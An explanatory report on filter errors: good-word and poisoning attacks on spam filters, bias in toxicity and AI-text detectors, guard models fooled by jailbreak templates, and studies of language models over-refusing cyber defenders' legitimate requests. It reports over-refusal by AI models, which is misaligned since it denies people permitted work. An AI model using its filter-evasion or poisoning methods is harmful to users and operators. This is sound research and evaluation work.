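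Which of the two filters is harder to game depends on what the attacker knows. Their average negative weights were almost the same (−0.023 for maximum entropy and −0.024 for naive Bayes), and only the extremes differed. A spammer who had to guess was unlikely to hit the extreme words, and against guesses naive Bayes was, if anything, the weaker filter. A spammer with feedback could search for those words, and then 9 were enough to get past the maximum entropy filter, the more accurate of the two, while naive Bayes took 29.

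An operator can trade some accuracy for resistance. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to attack than naive Bayes, and they expected that a heavier penalty would cost accuracy on ordinary mail. (In the extreme case of a filter with no negative weights, added words could never lower a score.)

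### Retraining

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was to retrain the filter often. If many spammers use the same good words, these words start to appear in messages labelled spam, and retraining removes their negative weights, as had already happened to the random dictionary words.

To test this, they took spam that the filters blocked and added good words one at a time until the message passed, up to a limit of 100 words. Depending on the word list, the original naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% or 87% less spam than before. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. The researchers then retrained each filter with a batch of the altered messages included, duplicating these to give them extra weight. On a separate batch, the retrained filters caught altered spam about as often as the original filters had caught ordinary spam, falling short by at most 0.15%. The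 maximum entropy filter recovered fully.

The result is encouraging but narrow. The attack on the retrained filters seems to have drawn on the same word lists as the retraining messages, so the test measured recovery from a known attack, not resistance to a new one. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of duplicates by its results on the test data, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would be in practice. They call the study preliminary and say they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The main alternative was a proposal by Dalvi and colleagues (2004) to treat filtering as a game and adjust the filter in advance. Lowd and Meek were sceptical of it because it assumed an attacker with complete knowledge and an optimal strategy.

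### Poisoning the training data

Frequent retraining has a cost of its own, because it turns the spammer's mail into training data. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of that data, so that the filter learns the wrong weights. A good word attack changes the message and leaves the filter alone, while poisoning changes the filter and can affect messages that the attacker never sent. (Graham-Cumming uses "poisoning" for both, though his experiments of 2004 only changed messages.)

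A mild form can happen without anyone planning it. If spammers add "agenda" to their messages and users report these as spam, the filter learns that "agenda" is suspicious and may send colleagues' agendas to the junk folder. Postini, which sold a different type of filter, warned of this effect. Graham-Cumming noticed that people's opinions on the danger tended to match what they were selling, so he looked for published measurements. He found one in a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Its precision dropped from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, mainly because it flagged more legitimate mail.

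Graham-Cumming also tried the opposite, poisoning a filter so that it would pass more spam. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He sent it many nearly empty spam messages, each containing one invented word, which made every real spam word look rarer in spam than it was. The share of spam it caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, and the filter can defeat the attack by discarding rare words. He concluded that poisoning was real, but either impractical or possible to defeat.

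*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a more worrying attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It assumes that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for instance every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker sends messages stuffed with words that are likely to occur in legitimate mail. Users or the filter correctly label these messages as spam, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

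A small number of messages can do a lot of damage because most words are rare. Before smoothing, SpamBayes gives each word a score of s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate ones. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" appears in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or 0.09, a strong sign of legitimate mail. If the filter then trains on 101 attack messages as spam, all containing "invoice", the word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.68, a sign of spam. The same 101 messages shift the scores of the other rare words they contain in the same way.

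In the experiments, attack messages making up 1% of the training set led SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, which Nelson and colleagues judged enough to make the filter unusable. The spammer gains because the victim either turns the filter off or searches the junk folder for real mail, and sees the advertisements either way.

Nelson and colleagues qualify the 1% figure by noting that each attack message contained some 90,000 different words. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, they held more than six times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker controlled most of the training text. In *interesting paper*, a 2008 post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason asked how large the messages had to be and suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from each one. He added that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years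 since the similar report of 2004. This is one person's observation and doesn't cover later years, but it fits with Graham-Cumming's view that the attack was impractical.

A narrower version of the attack needs less text and is harder to detect. To block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, the attacker sends the recipient spam containing words the bid will probably include, such as the names of the rival company and its products. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target messages, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets as spam or "unsure", though 20 targets is a small sample. The victim might never notice such an attack, since the filter would still work normally for all other mail.

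The researchers tested two defences. One measures how each new message affects the filter before allowing it into the training data. They trained small filters with and without the message and compared how many legitimate messages each classified correctly in a test set of 50 messages. Each message in the broad attack lowered that number by at least 6.8 on average, and ordinary spam lowered it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. The defence failed against the narrow attack, because that attack targeted a message that hadn't yet arrived, so no test set could contain it.

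The other defence resets the filter's thresholds using recent scores. Poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so new thresholds might still separate them. With this defence, SpamBayes no longer put any legitimate mail in the spam category. But when attack messages made up 1% of the training set, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", which leaves users to sort it themselves.

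### What mail filters check besides words

Spammers can easily change the words of a message, but building a record of honest sending takes time. According to Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes*, the company's current service checks the sender's reputation first, which stops most spam. The remaining messages then go through a malware scan, the customer's own rules and a content filter. Microsoft also keeps lists of malicious links and of domains known to send spam. In 2003, Graham recommended that filters concentrate on links because nearly every spam message needs one and spammers find it the hardest part to change.

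Google's *Gmail spam and authentication* (2026) describes two more sources of evidence. Gmail checks messages against three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which help a receiving service tell whether a message comes from the domain it names. It also uses reports from people who mark messages as spam. Gmail still considers words, too. According to Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages*, it may block an email because it contains words that look like spam or because its sender has a history of sending spam.

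These other signals also let a service rely less on its content filter. Microsoft's service agreement limits false positives to one in 250,000, whereas Lowd and Meek allowed one in ten. A filter that used words alone would need a very high threshold to come near Microsoft's limit, and the higher the threshold, the fewer words a spammer has to add to get a message past the filter.

The content filters have also changed. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam in 2024 than before. That is the company's own figure for accuracy, and it doesn't measure how well the model resists senders who study it. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes that question as understudied.

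## Who is wrongly blocked, and why

Unlike spammers, most people who write to a filtered service don't choose their words to get past the filter. But some write in ways that a classifier has learned to associate with abuse, cheating or hacking, because of their subject, dialect, level of English or job. Often they can avoid a false positive only by changing their subject or the way they normally write.

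### Identity terms

The bias of Google's early toxicity models against words such as "gay" is especially well documented because Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, published its own diagnosis. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in a test set from the same source, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 3/0.5). The network gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

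This can happen even if the raters made no mistakes. A network of this kind can learn to distinguish an insult from a self-description, but Dixon and colleagues argue that its training data had too few harmless examples for it to need to learn the difference.

To supply the missing examples, they listed 51 identity terms and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the terms with the most lopsided counts. They assumed that article text is not toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5% of them. For each term, they added enough text to lower its share of toxic examples to the dataset average. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length.

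To measure the effect, the researchers generated 77,000 artificial sentences, half toxic and half harmless, by inserting identity terms into templates. They compared the false positive rate for each term with the overall rate and added up the gaps. The repair reduced this total by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages increased it by 5%, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. On ordinary comments, the repair hardly changed the area under the ROC curve, which went from 0.960 to 0.959.

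The repair left most of the gap and covered only terms that someone had thought to list. Template sentences are also much simpler than what people write. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced a large test set of real comments in which crowd workers had marked references to identity. The test set revealed further, subtler bias in publicly available models.

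The harm from such a bias depends on how the operator uses the score. Dixon and colleagues point out that deleting every comment above the threshold makes it harder to discuss gay life. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" might even appear sooner than others.

### African American English

Adding harmless examples helps only if the labels are right. Wrong labels were part of the problem for African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

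Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each of two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensive language, and used a statistical model to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. Among tweets that the crowd workers had not called offensive, the first classifier labelled as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. Among tweets that the crowd workers had not called abusive, the second classifier labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

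The second classifier also made the opposite error more often for white-aligned English. Among tweets that workers had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, it passed 30.5% of those in white-aligned English as unobjectionable, but only 4.2% of those in African American English.

Comparing accuracy between the groups would have hidden the problem. The first classifier labelled 94.3% of the African American English tweets correctly, and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. Its training collection consisted largely of tweets found by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, and workers had labelled 77% of them offensive. When most labels are "offensive", a classifier that too readily calls a dialect offensive can still agree with most of them.

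Those labels are doubtful. In an experiment with 1,351 tweets, Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether each tweet could offend anyone. Given only the tweets, the workers answered yes for 42.5% of those in African American English. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if even part of the change was sincere, the original labels overstated how offensive tweets in the dialect were.

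Other collections had the same fault. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found systematic racial bias in all of the classifiers. These results come from models and data of the 2010s, so they don't give the error rates of moderation systems now in use.

### Detectors of AI-written text

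Schools and publishers use detectors to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Many of the early ones relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(word | preceding words)).

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to produce probable words, so low perplexity is some evidence of machine writing. But people with a limited English vocabulary also tend to choose common words.

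Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but only 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and these had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

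The two groups of writers differed in age and task as well as language, so the comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. Liang and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. Simplifying the word choices in the American essays raised the average share flagged from 5% to 57%. Enriching the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays lowered the share from 61% to 12%, even though AI had edited those essays.

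The samples were small, and most of the detectors used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In later tests, results have varied widely by detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 openly available detectors on texts that non-native writers sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages that well-known authors published before 2022. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the commercial detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's program. About half of the admissions cycles they covered predated ChatGPT.

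| Test | Human-written texts | Detectors | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 TOEFL essays | Seven detectors of 2023 | 61% on average |
| Park and colleagues | 104,752 texts by non-native writers | 13 open detectors | 0.0% to 100%, depending on the detector |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by well-known authors | Pangram | 0% |
| | | GPTZero | 0% |
| | | Originality.ai | 4% (10% for fiction) |
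| Isley and colleagues | Application essays from three cycles before ChatGPT | GPTZero | Virtually none |

The GPTZero admissions result is the most relevant to the bias that Liang and colleagues reported. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still uses perplexity. A detector can therefore use perplexity without flagging large numbers of non-native writers if its developer combines it with other evidence or sets the threshold high enough.

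This is good evidence for one detector used cautiously. Applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access, and they counted only essays that it labelled AI-written with high confidence. A university that acts on weaker signals should expect more false accusations. Even with no errors in 495 passages, the true error rate could be about 0.6%, or six false accusations per thousand honest essays.

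Free detectors still pose a serious risk of flagging human writing as AI-generated. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief on a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports that Pangram made almost no errors, while an open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text. According to The Decoder, the same study found that GPTZero and Originality.ai had false positive rates of at most 1% on longer texts but did worse on very short ones.

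The highest rates found by Park and colleagues partly reflect their method, since they converted all scores to a common scale and applied the same threshold to every detector. Their comparison of each text with a version corrected by a human editor is less sensitive to that choice. After editing, the share of texts wrongly flagged by a detector called MAGE fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while for Fast-DetectGPT it rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The author and the content were the same in both versions, so the detectors were responding to the polish of the English. (One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts.)

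Evidence for other groups is thinner. Some autistic writers have reported that detectors and teachers mistake their prose for AI output. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. With all posts cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and posting in an autism forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic. Perplexity doesn't explain the difference, because it was slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums.

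Replacing the detector with a reader's judgement doesn't solve the problem. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to rate how likely essays were to be AI-written. GPTZero had classed half of the essays as human and half as AI. Of the essays the officers thought more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero had classed about a third as human. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality and GPTZero's classification. An applicant can therefore lose marks for sounding like a machine without being accused and having a chance to respond.

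### Defenders who ask about attacks

People who defend computer systems have to discuss malware and break-ins in the same terms as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied how this affects defenders who ask language models for help. They collected 2,390 real exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive.

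The study measured refusals by three language models from 2024, rather than the verdicts of a separate filter. Their training to decline dangerous requests does the same job as a guard model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Together they refused 12.2%, or 291 requests.

The rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more secure) | 43.8% |
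| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task, so some of these rates may rest on few cases.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, Campbell (2026) concludes that the models rely heavily on surface vocabulary. But based on the paper's figures, these words seem to explain only a small part of the problem. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that only about 5% of requests contained one of the words and that those requests account for roughly an eighth of the refusals.

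Another test in the paper suggests that the models used more than single words. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier based only on whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorization had an area under the curve of 0.572, barely better than chance. One that used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, reached 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, which is harder to fix than a list of words. A defender's question about how an attack works resembles an attacker's in both meaning and vocabulary.

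Stating a legitimate purpose didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized or taking part in a competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers rewrote the requests to remove such statements, the rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to treat claims of authorization as a sign of deception, because attackers make them too. This shortcut would have some basis, since anyone can type such a claim and the model can't check it.

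The reported overall refusal rate is probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with a program that looked for phrases such as "I can't help", and they included vague or evasive answers. In a check of 200 responses, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human annotators counted 35%, so the researchers describe their rates as upper bounds. Overcounting is less of a problem for the differences between tasks, unless the program made more mistakes on some tasks than on others.

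### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released a language model, Claude Fable 5, with separate classifiers that it acknowledged would sometimes flag harmless requests. The classifiers screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any flagged request. Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

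That figure includes correct flags, so it is not a false positive rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about the screened subjects. Anthropic said it had set Fable 5 to hand over "most requests related to biology and chemistry". Suppose that 3% of sessions concern these subjects, and that the classifiers flag 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The classifiers would trigger in under 4% of all sessions, but a biologist would lose the better model in 90% of sessions about biology.

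People whose work involved these subjects soon complained. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, an unsigned digest, relays a complaint by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, about the fallback. The digest's headline is misleading, because Anthropic's 5% figure covers every kind of flagged request and doesn't measure how often greetings are blocked.

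Anthropic describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems, which it trains on examples derived from a written set of rules. The idea that the filter matched keywords was an outsider's guess. A classifier trained this way may still give some words too much weight, but Anthropic made the biology block broad on purpose. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic says it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked", knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

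In the same post, Anthropic said it had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the requests that now get through are harmless, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were false positives. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on dual-use content, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications, but the company gives no figure for how much harmful content either version missed.

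The update mainly helped some clinicians and people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, where researchers' honest questions most resemble dangerous ones, still went to another model (by then Claude Opus 5). Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

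### When false positives are worth accepting

Anthropic defends the broad block by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a false positive only sends a user to a weaker model. It adds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the damage if the filter passes a harmful request, and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Passing the request has an expected cost of pM, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

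p > F/(F + M).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the filter should flag any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. At that threshold, it would be acceptable to flag as many as 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one caught. The same formula supports the opposite policy for detectors of AI-written text. If a false accusation of cheating is 20 times as bad as a missed case, a school should act only when it is more than 95% certain.

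Campbell and colleagues reply that blocking defenders also makes computer systems less safe. F is therefore larger than it looks, because it includes the damage from a break-in that a defender could have stopped with the model's help. They add that attackers can use models without such restrictions, whereas defenders who work within an organisation's rules often can't. If so, blocking a harmful request prevents only a fraction r of the damage, and the threshold becomes F/(F + rM). If F is ten times as large as in the first example and r is one tenth, the filter should flag only requests with more than a 9% chance of being harmful.

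The disagreement is therefore largely about r, which differs between models. The 2024 models in the Scale AI study included Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download and modify, so a refusal probably did little to stop a determined attacker. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. If so, r would be close to 1 at release and would fall as other developers released models of similar ability without similar restrictions.

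The size of F is also uncertain. Campbell and colleagues show that the models refused the students' requests, but they don't show that teams facing more refusals defended their systems less well. Falling back to a weaker model harms the user less than refusing outright, if the weaker model can do the task.

Even where M is enormous, the argument justifies only a low threshold, not a classifier that is bad at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. If Anthropic's account of its August update is right, many of the false positives at launch happened because the model was released before the classifier was ready, not because they were necessary to catch dangerous requests. Whether the early release was worthwhile depends on how much the other users gained from having Fable 5 sooner.

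When a scientist and an attacker would send the same text, even a better classifier can't tell them apart by that text. Anthropic's answer is to check the person instead. At launch it gave selected cyber defenders a version of the model without the cybersecurity safeguards, and it planned similar access for biomedical researchers. Such programs reduce the harm that false positives do to established institutions. They are less useful to a student or small organisation that has no credentials, or that first needs the model's help during an attack.

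## What filters miss, and how tests expose it

A classifier that treats certain words as signs of harm will pass harmful messages that don't contain those words. Operators rarely hear about these misses, because the senders have no reason to complain. Such messages are also scarce in training data, because people who collect examples of hate speech often search for slurs, which rarely finds hostility expressed in ordinary words. One of the Twitter collections studied by Sap and colleagues was built this way. A test set split off from such a collection has the same gap.

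An average can hide a filter's failure on one kind of message, even when the test set contains that kind. Suppose a test set has 1,000 hateful comments, of which 900 contain a slur or an open threat and 100 use only ordinary words. A filter that catches 99% of the first group and 10% of the second has a recall of 90.1%. On a site where users have learned to avoid slurs, half of the hateful comments might use only ordinary words, and the same filter's recall would be 54.5%.

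### Minimal pairs

One way to find such a weakness is to change one thing in an input and check whether the verdict changes. The two versions form a minimal pair, meaning two inputs that differ as little as possible. Their verdicts should differ if the change alters the target and match otherwise. A functional test is a set of inputs that checks one ability, such as recognising that a writer is quoting an insult to condemn it.

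A hypothetical filter starts every sentence with a score of −1.0, adds 2.0 for "stupid" and 0.5 for "cruel", and flags any sentence that scores above 0.5. The table shows which sentences it flags in two minimal pairs.

| Sentence | Harmful? | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling disabled children stupid is cruel. | No | 0.82 | Flag (wrong) |
| Calling disabled children stupid is fair. | Yes | 0.73 | Flag (right) |
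| Disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. | Yes | 0.27 | Pass (wrong) |
| Disabled children should always be allowed in public schools. | No | 0.27 | Pass (right) |

The filter classifies two of the four sentences correctly, but never both sentences in a pair. Changing the threshold would not help, because the sentence that condemns the insult scores highest and the sentence that excludes the children scores lowest. Counting whole pairs is stricter than counting sentences, since a filter that flagged everything would also get half the sentences right but none of the pairs.

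The opposite check leaves the target alone. Replacing "disabled children" with "children with disabilities" should not change any of the verdicts.

Changing exactly one thing can be difficult, especially outside text. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) pairs questions with pictures. One picture shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and changing "behind" to "beyond" turns a safe question about where to stand into an unsafe one. A filter that reads only the text couldn't detect this. The researchers also made 60 pairs by editing the picture instead of the question, but in 46 of them the editing software altered other parts of the picture too. If a verdict changes on such a pair, the intended edit may not be the reason.

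### HateCheck

Functional testing comes from software engineering, and researchers had already used minimal pairs for other language tasks. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied both methods to hate speech. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations whose work concerns online hate, and reviewed earlier research on where classifiers fail. From this they listed 59 abilities to test and kept 29. They dropped abilities that depended on context outside the text, and those where people disagree about what is hateful, such as jokes.

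Eighteen of the tests contain different kinds of hateful statements. The other 11 contain harmless statements, each made by changing a hateful one as little as possible. Five trained annotators checked every statement, and the researchers removed those with weak agreement, along with all others built from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial services, Perspective API and SiftNinja, and two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on six of the tests.

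| Test | Right verdict | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open statements of hatred | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Implied contempt | Hateful | 71.4% | 61.4% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | Harmless | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
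| Hateful statements negated | Harmless | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective and the BERT models had learned more than a list of bad words, since they allowed almost all the harmless swearing and flagged most of the hateful kind. They failed when a few words reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase. Perspective was right on only 3.8% of the negated statements, so it judged both statements correctly in at most 3.8% of the pairs made up of a hateful statement and its negation. SiftNinja did much better on the negated statements, but only because it flagged so little, catching just 9% of all the hateful statements.

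The BERT models also show that an average score can hide large differences in accuracy across groups. On test data from their own collections, the models had almost the same F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, at 70.8 and 70.3. But on statements about disabled people, one model was right 71.0% of the time and the other 37.1%. On statements about women, the first of these was right 34.9% of the time and the other 52.3%.

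These results date from December 2020 and January 2021, so they don't describe the current versions of either service. The statements were short, about nine words on average, and all in English, though *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a functional test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. They recommend using such tests alongside a sample of real hate speech.

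### ToxiGen

HateCheck's hand-written templates can cover only the phrasings its makers thought of. ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues released in 2022, contains many machine-generated statements about groups of people. Some are hostile without using a slur, and others mention a group harmlessly. The sentence about excluding disabled children from public schools comes from ToxiGen.

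*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general language models on human-rated ToxiGen statements, 100 toxic and 100 harmless. OLMo-2-7B passed 72% of the toxic statements and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B passed only 1% of the toxic statements but flagged 94% of the harmless ones, including one from a person describing the relief of coming out to their parents. Their accuracies, about 63% and 53%, don't show that the two models fail in opposite ways.

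Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the six, flagged 19% of the harmless statements and missed 5% of the toxic ones, so a general model can separate the two fairly well. But Hu left out statements with mid-range toxicity ratings, which are probably the hardest to judge.

### BELLS

A jailbreak is a request worded or disguised to get a chatbot to answer something it would normally refuse. A guard model, which screens requests to a language model or its answers, can similarly learn to recognise the usual form of jailbreaks without learning what makes a request harmful.

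Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, built a benchmark called BELLS to test whether filters respond to harm or to the form of an attack. It has 990 plainly worded requests, split evenly among harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful ones cover 11 subjects, with 30 requests each. The researchers then put requests of all three kinds into the form of known attacks, producing more than 5,000 further items. A filter that responds to harm should flag the harmful requests in both forms and the harmless ones in neither.

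The tests covered five specialised systems and six general language models. The general models received a short instruction to classify each request as harmful or benign. The table shows seven of these eleven systems.

| System | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmful requests in attack form flagged | Plain harmless requests flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 85% | 87% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
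| Mistral Large (general) | 86% | 64% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86% | 80% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 67% | 78% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 1% | 80% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | 23% | 55% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | 5% | 55% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's summary table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns swapped, because the rates under "adversarial" match the paper's separate results for plain requests. The figures for plain requests above are averages of those separate results over the 11 subjects.)

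LLM Guard flagged most harmful requests in attack form but almost none of the plain ones. The researchers say in a blog post about the study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, that most of the specialised systems flagged every question in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. "Every" is probably too strong, since LangKit and Prompt Guard flagged only 55% of the harmful requests in attack form. The paper's text describes the same tendency but gives no rates.

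The BELLS score partly hides this failure. Detecting plain harmful requests counts for a quarter of the score, detecting harmful requests in attack form for another quarter, and passing plain harmless requests for half. Harmless requests in attack form aren't counted. A filter that never flagged anything would score 0.5. LLM Guard scored 0.7 while missing 99% of the plain harmful requests.

Whether this matters depends on what the filter is for. The developers of LLM Guard and Prompt Guard designed the tested components to detect attacks, not to judge content. One commenter on the blog post argued that this is reasonable if the chatbot itself refuses plain harmful requests, and that honest users don't write jailbreaks. Mariaccia and colleagues replied that a fiction writer might use an elaborate framing for harmless reasons. They also pointed out that Llama Guard 4, which Meta did design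 to judge content, flagged only 63% of plain harmful requests on average, a smaller share than any of the general models did.

All six general models had higher BELLS scores than the specialised systems, but the gap between the weakest of them, Mistral Large, and NeMo was only 0.005, well within the margin of error. NeMo works by giving instructions to GPT-3.5, a general model, so the comparison doesn't fully separate general from specialised systems. The study also favours the general models in some ways. GPT-4 supplied the first round of labels, and human reviewers checked those for the harmful and borderline requests. The harmless requests were very mild, such as a question about films, so they were unlikely to trigger the false positives that general models tend to make on requests that sound risky. The tests date from early 2025, so newer versions of either type may do better.

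A commenter also objected that using a model to monitor itself roughly doubles a service's computing costs. The researchers suggested using a cheaper general model instead, which they guessed would add about 10%, but they hadn't tested this.

A model can also judge a request correctly and still respond to it wrongly. When the researchers compared the models' verdicts with their answers to the same requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of them and Mistral Large on more than half. In some cases a model answered a request it had labelled harmful, and in others it refused one it had labelled benign. Using the same model as a separate check can therefore catch harmful requests that it would otherwise answer.

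### Safety-Flag

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, can be used to compare general models and guard models of more similar size. It combines ToxiGen with six other public test sets. Hu took about 200 items from each, half of them harmful, and converted the labels to "flag" or "don't flag". The comparison with guard models leaves out one set, on everyday moral judgements that the guards weren't built to make, so the rates below are averages over the other six.

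| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% | 0.178 |
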